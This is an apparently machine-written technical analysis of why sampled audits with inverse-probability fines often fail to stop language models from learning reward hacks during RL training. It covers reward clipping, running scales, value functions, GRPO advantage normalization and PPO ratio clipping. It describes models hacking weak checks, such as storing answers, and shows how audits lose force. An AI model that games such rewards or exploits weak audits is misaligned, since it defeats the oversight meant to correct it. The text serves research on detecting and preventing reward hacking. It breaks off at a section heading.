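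However, applying their rule to audit weights batch by batch would be a mistake. Suppose ordinary outputs have weight 1 and caught hacks have weight 100. A batch without a catch has an effective sample size of 256 and keeps its full learning rate. A single catch reduces the effective sample size to about 12 and the learning rate to 22% of its full value. For the one-parameter policy, this changes the average update from −0.19 to about +0.04, which favors hacking. The reduction has to be fixed in advance, or at least not depend on which hacks the trainer catches.

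### What happens between catches

In the work on rare labels, waiting for a label often does no harm. The algorithm in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) updates only after rounds in which it has asked for feedback, and Frank and colleagues estimated the value of a policy that did not change. But a language model trained on the proxy reward keeps changing between the audits that catch hacking, and those changes make hacking more likely.

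For the one-parameter policy with learning rate η, a batch without a catch raises the log-odds of hacking by ηh(1 − h), and a batch of 256 yields 256hp catches on average. Per expected catch, the log-odds therefore rise by

η(1 − h) / (256p).

When hacks are rare, the rise in the log-odds of hacking by the time the trainer can expect a catch hardly depends on the hack rate, because a lower rate makes catches less frequent but also makes the policy move more slowly between them. At p = 0.01, the rise is about 0.39η, and one catch then lowers the log-odds by about twice as much. A hack rate of 1% therefore grows to about 1.5% before the expected catch with η = 1, and to more than 20% with η = 10.

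Audits catch more hacks when the model hacks more often, so the process partly corrects itself. But recovery from a long unlucky stretch can be slow. At a hack rate of 99%, the average update is about 19 times smaller than at 25%, because almost every output is a hack and there is little else to reinforce.

Real training runs are short enough for this to matter. Li and colleagues trained a LeetCode model without audits, and its hack rate more than doubled within forty steps. In the running example, forty batches at p = 0.01 and a 25% hack rate would contain only about 26 catches. If the learning rate were divided by 100, the same training would take 4,000 steps instead of forty.

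On the other hand, with a learning rate of about 0.16, the one-parameter policy would match the growth that Li and colleagues saw, and its log-odds would rise by only 0.06 between catches at p = 0.01. That wait would be acceptable if the hack rate were the only concern. The more serious concern is the noise that a fine of 200 adds to every other parameter, which this calculation doesn't include.

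Hacking may also speed up during a wait. Moya and colleagues show that the growth of hacks as a share of accepted outputs depends on two effects. The first, which they call hack bias, arises because hacks contribute to the cheap reward's gradient in proportion to their share, so a larger share strengthens the push toward more hacking. The second can reinforce or outweigh hack bias, depending on whether the changes that make correct outputs more likely than rejected ones also favor hacks over correct outputs.

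In simulations with a simple policy, the effect of training on the proxy reward depended heavily on the share of accepted outputs that were hacks at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness improved. At 30%, it rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. If the share grows from 10% to 30% before an audit catches a hack, the delay does more harm than losing a few batches of progress, because further training on the proxy reward can eventually reduce correctness.

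Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a check that tested only the last two digits. At the start, the model produced a mix of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO without audits, the check accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With their gradient correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. This is encouraging for partial audits, but a quarter is a high audit rate. At a hack rate of 30%, a weighted penalty has about 5 times the variance of a full audit at p = 0.25 and about 142 times at p = 0.01.

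## Reward clipping and the learned value function

Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Averaging over more batches reduces the noise described in the previous section, but it does not restore the part of a fine that clipping removes, because clipping acts on each output separately, before any averaging.

Suppose the trainer caps fines at B. Once the weighted fine exceeds B, a caught hack loses only B, and the expected fine is pB. In the running example with B = 10:

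| Audit probability | Weighted fine | Fine after the cap | Expected fine | Average reward of a hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 10 | 0.1 | +0.9 |

When a hack gains g = 1 point and clipping caps the fine at B = 10 points, an audit rate of p = 0.1 makes the expected fine equal to the gain. At p = 0.01, the expected fine is only 0.1 points, so a hack still gains 0.9 points on average. Training discourages hacking only if pB exceeds g, so the audit rate has to be above g/B, which is 10% here, however large the fine is before clipping.

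Software usually clips the total reward instead of the penalty. Catching a hack then lowers its reward from +1 to −10, a loss of 11 points, and the threshold becomes g/(g + B), or about 9.1%. At p = 0.1, the average reward for a hack is −0.1.

Clipping does more damage when audit probabilities vary. In the earlier detector example, the fine was 2.44 for flagged outputs and 100 for the rest, which the trainer audited 2% of the time. A cap of 10 leaves the first fine unchanged and reduces the second to 10. A flagged hack still earns an average reward of −1, but a hack that the detector misses now earns +0.8. The policy again learns to evade the detector, even though the trainer divided each fine by the correct probability.

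### Atari scores and Pop-Art

Reward limits became common with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play many Atari games with the same training settings. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that rewards differed so much between games that DQN clipped both the rewards and its prediction errors to [−1, 1]. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 25, but DQN counted both as 1. An agent trained this way maximizes how often it scores instead of how much, which works well in most Atari games. Clipping would work badly for audits, because a caught hack could lose at most 2 points, so the trainer would have to audit more than half of all hacks.

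Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed *Pop-Art* as a replacement. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the network has to predict, and trains the network on the normalized target (Y − μ)/σ. Each time μ and σ change, it also adjusts the weights w and bias b of the last layer:

w_new = (σ/σ_new) w,  b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.

This keeps the network's predictions in original units unchanged when an unusual target changes the scale. If each new target has weight β in the running statistics, no normalized target can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in absolute value. With β = 0.0001, that limit is about 100, whether the penalty is 200 or 2,000.

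On 32 of 57 Atari games, a DQN variant with Pop-Art and no clipping did at least as well as the clipped version. Its *Ms. Pac-Man* agent learned to hunt ghosts. But scores fell in some games. In *Time Pilot*, the unclipped agent went after a valuable mothership and scored fewer points than the clipped agent, which shot at everything.

According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later Atari agents mostly switched to *target compression*, which applies a squashing function to the values the network learns. Squashing weakens a rare fine as clipping does, but less severely. If a trainer replaced each reward with the square root of its size, keeping the sign, a caught hack at p = 0.01 would get −14.1 instead of −199, and the average reward of a hack would be +0.85.

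### Limits in current training libraries

Three widely used libraries for training language models handle this differently:

- OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* lists a range to which the library clamps raw rewards before it computes advantages. The default is −10 to 10.
- Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, a page in the documentation of the TRL library, lists a clipping range for this one algorithm. The default is no clipping.
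- verl's *Config Explanation*, updated in 2026, lists no option for clipping or scaling rewards. Users can supply their own reward function, which could of course do either.

A trainer who adds a weighted fine through a custom reward function in OpenRLHF and keeps the defaults gets the B = 10 case above. In Li and colleagues' Countdown-Code setup, a caught hack would receive a reward of −5.94 at p = 0.28, which is within this range. With the same rewards but an audit rate below about 18%, the reward for a caught hack would fall below −10 and be clipped.

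### Dividing by a running scale

Older PPO code often rescales rewards before clipping them. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) describes the version in OpenAI's Baselines library. This version keeps a discounted running sum of rewards, divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum over the run so far, and then clips the result, usually to [−5, 5] or [−10, 10]. OpenRLHF offers a related option that normalizes rewards by a running mean and standard deviation.

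A running scale changes the rewards of unrelated outputs as well as the fined one, while a hard cap changes only the fined output's reward. Suppose each output gets one reward, the sum restarts with every output, and half of all outputs score 1 and half score 0. The standard deviation is then 0.5, so a pass is scaled to 2. If hacks have become rare, at 1% of outputs, and the first catch at p = 0.01 comes after ten batches, a single reward of −199 among about 2,560 outputs raises the standard deviation to about 4. A pass is then scaled to 0.25. Without another catch, the standard deviation would take roughly 200 batches to fall back to 1.

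Dividing by the scale weakens the fine because the scale jumps when the trainer catches a hack. A constant scale would be harmless, since it would change the fine and the gain by the same factor. The 26 or so hacks in those first ten batches earned 2 points each after scaling, for a total of about 51. The code updates the scale before dividing, so the caught hack receives −199/4, or about −50. Before scaling, the fine was nearly eight times the total reward of those hacks, but after scaling the two are about equal. If the code then clips at −10, the fine cancels only about a fifth of what the hacks earned.

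Once the statistics include many fines, scaling reduces how much of each fine the clip removes. At a hack rate of 25% and p = 0.01, the standard deviation settles near 10, so a limit of −10 after scaling corresponds to about −100 before it. The expected fine is then about 1, which just cancels the gain from hacking. But this depends on hacks being common. At a hack rate of 1%, the standard deviation settles near 2 and the expected fine is about 0.2, which is less than the gain. If the scale followed the current hack rate closely, training could not push that rate much below 25%. Statistics that cover the whole run would delay this effect because they still include the earlier fines. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that old fines drop out of Pop-Art's statistics sooner because it uses recent data.

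### What the value function learns

In PPO, the audit penalty also affects the value function, whose prediction serves as the baseline. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) defines the value of a state as the expected return when the policy chooses all later actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far.

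Before the first token, the state is only the prompt, so every answer has the same baseline. Suppose a quarter of answers are hacks, a quarter are correct and half are honest failures. With weighted audits, their average reward is ¼ · (−1) + ¼ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0. An uncaught hack and a correct solution both score 1, so both get an advantage of +1. A perfectly trained value function would not distinguish them, because it predicts the average over all answers, whichever one the policy then generates.

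The value function can learn that average from squared error, but rare fines make learning slow and unstable. If the value function predicts 0.5, an ordinary reward of 0 or 1 is off by 0.5, while a reward of −199 is off by 199.5. The fined output's squared error is about 160,000 times larger, and its gradient with respect to the prediction is about 400 times larger. A learning rate that moves the prediction 1% of the way to each target would take it from 0.5 to about −1.5 after one fine. Until later outputs raise the prediction above 0 again, even an honest failure, with a reward of 0, looks better than expected.

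Van Hasselt and colleagues tested a similar case outside reinforcement learning. They trained a small network to predict numbers between 0 and 1,023, except that every thousandth target was 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent did best with a small learning rate, which avoided harmful jumps, but the network then learned very little between the large targets. Pop-Art's best learning rate was ten times higher, and it performed much better.

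### Value clipping and the Huber loss

Many PPO implementations also limit how far the value function can move. Let V be the current prediction, V_old the prediction when the output was sampled, and R the target. The loss is

max[(V − R)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − R)²].

With V_old = 0.5, R = −199 and OpenRLHF's default limit of 0.5, the fine lowers V until it passes 0. Below 0, the clipped prediction stays at 0 and the second term is larger, so the fined output no longer lowers V. The first gradient step can overshoot this limit because the two terms are equal until V has moved. The forum thread *PPO Reward Scaling* quotes a comment in the RLlib library's settings warning that the right limit depends on the scale of the rewards.

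Another option is the *Huber loss*, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so an output's effect on the gradient stops growing once its error passes a threshold. Clipping prediction errors, as DQN does, has the same effect on the gradient. With a threshold of 1, a fine of 200 affects the gradient no more than a fine of 3, and the best prediction for the prompt above is about 0.5 instead of the true average of 0.

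How much this matters depends on how PPO computes advantages. It usually uses *generalized advantage estimation*, in which a parameter λ controls how much the advantages rely on the value function. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the defaults in both verl and OpenRLHF, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the value predicted just before that token. A poor prediction then adds noise to the gradient but does not change its expected value, because the prediction does not depend on which token comes next.

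With a smaller λ, the final reward counts for less at earlier tokens. Engstrom and colleagues used λ = 0.95 for PPO in simulated walking tasks. At that setting, a penalty's direct weight falls to about 0.6% a hundred tokens before the end, so a reward of −199 contributes only about −1.2 there. Most of the signal has to come from the value function, which takes the text so far as input and may detect that the model has started to store answers instead of sorting.

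If the value function has learned the correct average of −1 for a text in which the model has chosen to hack, it discourages that choice in every output, whether or not the trainer audits the output. This would remove much of the audit noise. But at p = 0.01, a value function trained with the Huber loss would predict +0.99 instead, because the 99 uncaught hacks outweigh the caught one. The choice to hack would then get an advantage of about +0.5, even if the software never clipped the reward. Value clipping probably has a similar effect, though the result also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over each batch.

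### Why trainers keep the limits

The main argument for clipping rewards is that it keeps training stable. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent learned all 57 Atari games. Without Pop-Art, its median score was close to 60% of human performance with clipped rewards and close to 0% with unclipped rewards. With Pop-Art, it scored 110% with clipping and 101% without, so most of the benefit of clipping came from controlling the scale of the rewards.

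*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a similar result for A2C, a policy-gradient method with a learned value function, on a simple game called Catch. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 reduced A2C's score from 0.993 to 0.002, but with Pop-Art the score was 0.996. These experiments changed the size of all rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about rare fines.

The evidence for specific forms of clipping in PPO is mixed. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on two walking tasks with every combination of four implementation details. Reward scaling and two others had a significant effect, but value clipping did not. They did not test reward clipping separately. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on malware detection, recommends value clipping for large rewards. In experiments with language models, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found two setups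 that converged. One combined reward scaling with value clipping, and the other normalized and clipped only rewards and advantages. The paper advises against mixing the two setups.

Clipping also limits the effect of mistakes in the audit process. Without it, a correct solution that an audit wrongly rejects at p = 0.01 receives a reward of −199, and a bug that records p as 0.0001 would produce a fine of 20,000.

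A trainer can keep some of this protection without losing the fine by clipping the reward before subtracting it. This still guards against extreme scores from a reward model. Another option is to set the lower limit just below the largest fine the trainer intends to impose, which means −19 at p = 0.1 and −199 at p = 0.01. The trainer could also divide all rewards by 20, so that a caught hack at p = 0.01 receives −9.95, which is within OpenRLHF's default range. A pass is then worth only 0.05, and with plain gradient steps the learning rate has to be 20 times higher to compensate. Rescaling without such an adjustment can stop learning. On Catch, A2C scored close to random when its rewards were multiplied by 0.001, and Pop-Art did not help.

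## Advantage normalization

Even if the reward limits don't reduce a fine, it can still shrink when the trainer computes advantages. Many trainers normalize advantages by subtracting an average reward and dividing by a standard deviation. Weighted audits still match a full audit on average after the subtraction, but not after the division, which is nonlinear because a large fine also increases the standard deviation.

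GRPO normalizes within each group. For K outputs to the same prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_K, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the K rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Whole-batch normalization uses the same formula, with the mean and standard deviation of all outputs in the batch. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also describes a mixed version, which subtracts the group mean and then normalizes across the batch.

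Advantage normalization controls the size of the updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that very large advantages can make an update too aggressive and tiny ones can make it vanish. However, normalization also weakens a fine that is very large because it is rare.

### The largest possible advantage

Li and colleagues prove that no normalized advantage in a group of K outputs can be larger than (K − 1)/√K in absolute value. Let eⱼ = rⱼ − r̄ be the deviation of output j from the group mean. The deviations sum to zero, so eᵢ is minus the sum of the other K − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that sum is at most K − 1 times the sum of the squares. All K squares together add up to (K − 1)σ², so

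eᵢ² ≤ (K − 1) · ((K − 1)σ² − eᵢ²).

Moving the eᵢ² terms to one side gives K · eᵢ² ≤ (K − 1)²σ², and therefore |eᵢ|/σ ≤ (K − 1)/√K. Adding ε to the advantage's denominator shrinks its magnitude, so the bound still holds. This bound is for σ calculated with K − 1 in the denominator. With K instead, the bound is √(K − 1), which is only slightly higher.

An output's advantage approaches this bound as its fine grows. As its reward R becomes increasingly negative while the other rewards stay the same, the group mean approaches R/K, which leaves the fined output (K − 1)|R|/K below the mean and every other output |R|/K above it. The standard deviation approaches |R|/√K. Dividing by it cancels |R|, so the fined output's advantage tends to −(K − 1)/√K and every other advantage tends to +1/√K. For K = 8, these limits are −2.47 and +0.35.

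In the running example, a typical group has two hacks, two correct solutions and four honest failures. If the trainer catches one of the hacks, the normalized advantages are:

| Fine | Caught hack | Uncaught hack and correct solutions | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.94 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 2 | −1.77 | +1.06 | −0.35 |
| 20 | −2.47 | +0.44 | +0.29 |
| 200 | −2.47 | +0.36 | +0.35 |

Raising the penalty from 20 to 200 barely changes the caught hack's advantage, but it removes most of the group's training signal about the task, because a correct solution and a failure now get nearly the same advantage. The uncaught hack also keeps a positive advantage, however large the penalty on the caught one.

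### Four hacks and four failures

Li and colleagues work through a group from Countdown-Code with four hacks and four failures. At their audit rate of 28%, a caught hack receives a reward of −5.94, an uncaught hack 1.2 and a failure 0.2. If the trainer catches only one of the four hacks, that hack gets an advantage of −2.42, close to the limit. The three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each and the failures +0.17 each.

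The *hack mass* of a group is the sum of its hacks' advantages divided by K. A negative value pushes the policy away from hacking. Here it is (−2.42 + 3 · 0.59)/8, or about −0.08. The number of catches varies, so the expected hack mass is an average over all the possibilities:

| Hacks caught | Chance | Hack mass, mean subtracted only | Hack mass, fully normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | +0.25 | +0.47 |
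| 1 | 42% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 24% | −0.64 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 6% | −1.09 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 1% | −1.54 | −0.47 |
| Average | | −0.25 | +0.016 |

If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the hack mass is −0.25 under a full audit and averages −0.25 under weighted audits. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, the hack mass is −0.468 under a full audit and +0.468 with no audit. Weighted audits then average +0.016, so they nearly cancel the push toward hacking but do not reverse it.

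Dividing by the standard deviation gives groups without a catch more weight. Their standard deviation is 0.53, so the division nearly doubles their push toward hacking. One catch raises a group's standard deviation to 2.37, so the division more than halves its push away from hacking. *PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with inverse-probability weights, the numerator and the standard deviation depend on the same rewards, so the average of their ratio is generally not the ratio of their true values. The paper's method finishes only some partly written outputs and uses such weights to correct the gradient estimate for that selection. The paper's proof that this estimate is unbiased doesn't cover division by the standard deviation.

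At lower audit rates, the expected hack mass returns to its value without audits. Li and colleagues prove this from another bound. A group with h hacks has a hack mass of at most

C = √(h(K − h)(K − 1)/K³)

in absolute value, whatever its rewards. A catch can therefore change the hack mass by at most 2C. The chance of at least one catch is at most hp, so on average audits change the hack mass by at most 2C · hp, which goes to zero with p. Without the division, the effect of a catch would grow in proportion to 1/p and make up for the lower chance.

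In the group with four hacks, C is 0.468, the same as the hack mass without audits. At p = 0.01, the trainer catches at least one hack in 3.9% of such groups. The expected hack mass is therefore at least 0.468 − 0.039 · 0.935, or about +0.43, however large the fine.

### When only the sign of the reward matters

The fine loses all influence in a group with one hack and seven failures. Whether or not the trainer catches it, the hack is the only output with a different reward, so its advantage is at the limit: +2.47 if it escapes and −2.47 if the trainer catches it and pays it less than a failure. The expected advantage is

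2.47 · (1 − 2p),

which is negative only if p is above one half. A fine of 2,000 does no more here than one just large enough to put a caught hack below a failure.

Li and colleagues use the two-output version to show that weighted audits can work under this division. With one hack and one failure, the hack's expected advantage is (1 − 2p)/√2, so training still discourages the hack when the audit probability p is above one half. Saturation is mainly a problem when audits are rare.

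*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) reports the same effect with penalties for wrong answers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With λ = 4.5, answering has a positive expected reward only if the model is right more than 82% of the time. But when the model rarely answers, a group contains at most one answer, and that answer's normalized advantage depends only on whether it was right. Every penalty then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so training encourages answering whenever the model is right more than half the time.

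Exact calculations for penalties from 1 to 9 showed that the size of the penalty made no difference when answers were rare. Training a small decision layer on top of a frozen language model with 1.5 billion parameters gave the same result. The experiments that trained the whole model used an algorithm without the division step of advantage normalization, so they do not test this effect.

### Auditing single outputs or whole groups

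With the division, auditing single outputs and auditing whole groups no longer give the same expected gradient. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) shows how large the difference can be in a different problem, where an unreliable tool is called either separately for each output or once, with the result shared across the group.

In Gupta's main example, one action always earns 0.9, while the other earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The policy chooses each action half the time. If ε is zero, shifting all rewards or multiplying them by a positive constant does not change normalized advantages. Subtracting 0.9 from each reward and multiplying by 10 therefore gives an equivalent example, in which a failure earns 0 and a hack earns 1 with probability 0.8 and −9 otherwise. These are the rewards in the running example at p = 0.2, where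 the fine is 10. Separate tool calls correspond to auditing single outputs, and a shared result corresponds to auditing whole groups.

The table gives the expected update to the log-odds of hacking. The first two columns of updates are Gupta's results, and the last follows from the same formula.

| Group size | Single outputs | Whole groups | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.25 |
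| 8 | +0.11 | +0.28 | −0.46 |
| 16 | +0.01 | +0.29 | −0.48 |
| 64 | −0.08 | +0.30 | −0.50 |

Larger groups help if the trainer audits single outputs. A group of 64 contains about six caught hacks on average, so the standard deviation varies less from group to group, but the update is still about a sixth as strong as under a full audit. Whole-group audits do not benefit, because the trainer catches either all the hacks in a group or none. The expected update is then proportional to the chance that hacks beat failures minus the chance that they lose, which is 0.8 − 0.2 regardless of the size of the fine. The ordering is the same in Li and colleagues' group with four hacks, where auditing the whole group 28% of the time gives a hack mass of +0.206, compared with +0.016 for single outputs.

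Saturation can even help. Li and colleagues consider a group of 16 with eight hacks, two correct solutions and six failures, in which a pass earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5. The audit probability is 0.4, and a caught hack receives a fixed, unweighted −11.5. Auditing single outputs gives an expected hack mass of −0.149, and auditing whole groups gives +0.033.

The first catch in a group accounts for a large share of the possible reduction in hack mass. In a group with eight hacks and no catches, each hack has an advantage of +0.75 and the hack mass is +0.375. One catch lowers the hack mass by 0.35, to +0.025, partly because the caught hack gets −3.45 and partly because the larger standard deviation lowers the other seven from +0.75 to +0.55. Catching all eight lowers it by 0.854, to −0.479, which is less than three times the effect of the first catch. Catches therefore reduce hack mass more when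 they are spread across groups. Single-output audits catch at least one hack in 98% of such groups, whereas whole-group audits leave 60% of groups untouched, and every hack in those keeps its full advantage.

A smaller penalty can reverse this ordering. If a caught hack receives a reward of 0 instead of −11.5, the hack mass is +0.116 with whole-group audits and +0.132 with single-output audits. A penalty of that size barely raises the standard deviation but still lowers the group mean, so the uncaught hacks get higher advantages. If the trainer catches three of the eight hacks, the advantage of each of the other five rises from +0.75 to +1.09.

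### Normalizing over the whole batch

The bound holds for any set of outputs, so it applies to a whole batch if K is replaced with the batch size. With 256 outputs, a single fined output can reach −15.9, and every other output tends to +0.06. A fine therefore keeps more of its size than in a group of eight. At p = 0.01, there are 99 uncaught hacks for each caught one, but a caught hack offsets only about 2.6 hacks from groups without a catch under group normalization, and about 16 hacks from batches without a catch under whole-batch normalization.

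For batches made up of 32 of the typical groups above, with single-output audits, the expected hack mass is:

| Audit probability | Normalized by group | Normalized by batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.35 |
| 0.1 | +0.14 | −0.08 |
| 0.01 | +0.22 | +0.11 |
| No audits | +0.23 | +0.25 |

At p = 0.1, whole-batch normalization still discourages hacking, while group normalization encourages it. At p = 0.01, both encourage it.

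With the higher limit, a catch weakens the training signal from the other 255 outputs in the batch. In a batch without a catch, a pass has an advantage of about +1 and a failure about −1. After one catch at p = 0.01, a pass gets +0.10 and a failure +0.02, so the difference between them shrinks about 25-fold. With plain gradient steps, the roughly 47% of batches that contain a catch at this rate therefore contribute very little to learning the task. With group normalization, the same catch affects only seven other outputs.

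Normalizing by batch and normalizing by group also bias training in different ways. Dividing a whole batch's advantages by one number scales its gradient without changing the direction. The bias arises between batches, because batches that contain a catch get less weight than those that don't. Group normalization divides each group by a different number, so it can turn a single batch's gradient toward hacking even when the batch contains enough catches that its unnormalized gradient would point away from hacking.

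*REINFORCE++* (2025) argues for whole-batch normalization because the mean and standard deviation approach constants as the batch grows, for example to 1,024 outputs, and the bias disappears. This is true in the limit, but when fines are rare, the number of catches matters more than the number of outputs. At p = 0.01 and a hack rate of 25%, a batch of 1,024 contains only about 2.6 catches on average, and one batch in thirteen contains none. The standard deviation in a batch with no catches is 0.5, compared with about 10 in the long run. At p = 0.1 and the same hack rate, a batch of 256 contains 6.4 catches on average, which is why the table shows the right sign there.

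Some trainers lose part of this benefit by normalizing over less than the full batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that many PPO implementations normalize each minibatch separately, which makes the statistics noisier when minibatches are small. In a minibatch of 32, a fined output's normalized advantage has a lower limit of −5.5, so saturation is closer to the group case than to the full-batch case.

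### Removing the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) proposed this for a different reason, in a variant of GRPO called *Dr. GRPO*. When nearly all outputs for a prompt succeed or nearly all fail, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives that prompt extra weight. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by response length, because that division penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one.

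*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards when every reward is 0 or 1. Let x be the success rate on a prompt. With very large groups, Dr. GRPO increases the average of x, while GRPO increases the average of 2 arcsin √x. The slope of this function is 1/√(x(1 − x)), so GRPO gives a small improvement about five times as much weight at a success rate of 1% or 99% as at 50%.

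Dividing by the group's standard deviation also gives extra weight to hacks on hard prompts, where a hack may be the only output in its group of eight that passes. Its advantage is then +2.47, compared with +0.94 for a hack in a group where half the outputs pass. Without the division, the two values are +0.875 and +0.5. Removing the division therefore reduces the extra reinforcement for hacks on the hardest prompts, even when the trainer catches none of them.

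The main benefit of dropping the division in audited training is that the expected gradient again matches that of a full audit. In single Countdown-Code runs with weighted audits, Li and colleagues found late hack rates of 0.8% without the division and 19% with it. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) covers training without audits, for language-model agents that work on long tasks and rarely succeed. It reports that the division alone determined whether training was catastrophic or benign. The rewards there included a bonus for accurate predictions.

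The division does not always matter this much. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports that on a set of opinion questions, GRPO did about equally well with and without the division for groups of two, and slightly worse with it for groups of four. The effect was larger with a bonus for diverse answers. In the paper's calculations, the division moved the policy's final probabilities by up to 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the predicted values. This agreement gives some reason to trust the hack-mass calculations above, although a diversity bonus is much less extreme than a fine of 200.

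Liu and colleagues' own experiments provide less evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math questions, Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers from growing steadily longer. But Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by response length, and they attribute the growth to the division by length.

Without any division, however, nothing dampens the noise from rare fines. In the typical group at p = 0.01, a caught hack has an advantage of −174.5, each of the other passes has +25.5 and each failure has +24.5. Normalization would have reduced these to between −2.5 and +0.4. The large values are necessary for the average to be right, but they let a single batch move the policy much further, in a direction that depends heavily on which hack the trainer happened to catch.

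A trainer who still wants to control the scale can divide by a number that does not depend on the audits, such as a constant or the standard deviation of the group's rewards before any penalties. The expected advantages then equal those of a full audit divided by the same number. The standard deviation needs a minimum value, though, because it is zero when all eight outputs pass, and dividing a penalty by an ε of 0.0001 would multiply it by 10,000. The trainer can also normalize first and then add the audit correction to the advantages.

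## PPO ratio clipping, gradient clipping and Adam

After the reward and advantage steps, PPO ratio clipping, gradient clipping and Adam can still limit how much a fine changes the parameters. In the running example at p = 0.01, a caught hack has an advantage of −199 if the baseline is 0 and no earlier step has clipped or normalized it. Ratio clipping doesn't change this advantage but limits how many updates can use it. Gradient clipping and Adam act on the gradient averaged over the batch, and both take smaller steps relative to that gradient when the batch contains a caught hack.

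### The clipped objective

Let ρ be a token's probability ratio and A its advantage. For each token, PPO and GRPO maximize

L = min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2. If A is negative, the smaller product is the one with the larger ratio, so the objective simplifies to

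L = A · max(ρ, 1 − ε).

Because ∇ρ = ρ ∇ log π, its gradient is

∇L = ρA ∇ log π if ρ > 1 − ε, and 0 if ρ < 1 − ε.

At ρ = 1, the token's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, with the advantage at full size. The gradient is zero when ρ is below 1 − ε for a negative advantage, or above 1 + ε for a positive one. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a system for training language models on TPU chips, writes this rule as a mask that multiplies each token's gradient by 1 or 0, depending on ρ and the advantage's sign but not its size.

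If the trainer makes one update per batch, every ratio is 1 when it computes the gradient, so the clip has no effect. But a trainer can make several updates per batch unintentionally. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) points out that verl can split a batch into minibatches and update after each one, whereas TRL only repeats updates on the full batch. The same recipe can therefore trigger clipping in one library and not in the other.

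### How far one batch can use a fine

Suppose a hack depends on one token, such as the one that starts a table of stored answers, and that token appears in one output per batch. Suppose also that each update changes the token's log-probability by 0.001 · ρA. With a fine of 200, the first update lowers the ratio to 0.82 and the second lowers it to 0.70, which is below the clipping limit of 0.8. The gradient is then zero, so the fine has no effect on further updates from that batch. With a fine of 20, the ratio crosses the limit after 13 updates and stops at 0.79. With smaller steps, both ratios would stop just below 0.8.

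A larger fine therefore reaches the clipping limit sooner but does not change it. If each catch multiplies the token's probability by 0.8, reducing it a hundredfold takes about 21 catches, because 0.8²¹ ≈ 0.009. At an audit probability of p = 0.01, the policy would produce about 2,100 such hacks in the meantime, and the ordinary reward would reinforce nearly all of them.

The table shows the expected change in the token's log-probability over 100 batches with four updates each:

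| Audit probability | From uncaught hacks | From caught hacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | +0.36 | −0.74 | −0.38 |
| 0.01 | +0.40 | −0.36 | +0.03 |

At p = 0.1, four updates are too few to reach the limit, and the total is close to that of a full audit. At p = 0.01, the fine contributes to only two of its four updates, while each uncaught hack contributes to all four, so training slightly favors the hack. Without the clip, the total in the last row would be −0.22.

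The limit applies to each token separately, so the probability of a whole text can fall much faster than that of any one token. If 21 of its tokens each drop to 0.8 of their former probability, the text becomes about a hundred times less likely after one batch. This suppresses that particular text, but the policy can still start the same hack and finish it in other words if the token that commits it to hacking has lost only a fifth of its probability.

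If the trainer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, the ratio clip matters much less. A caught hack in a group of eight then has an advantage no lower than −2.47, and four updates in this example would lower the ratio only to 0.99.

### Ratios outside the limits

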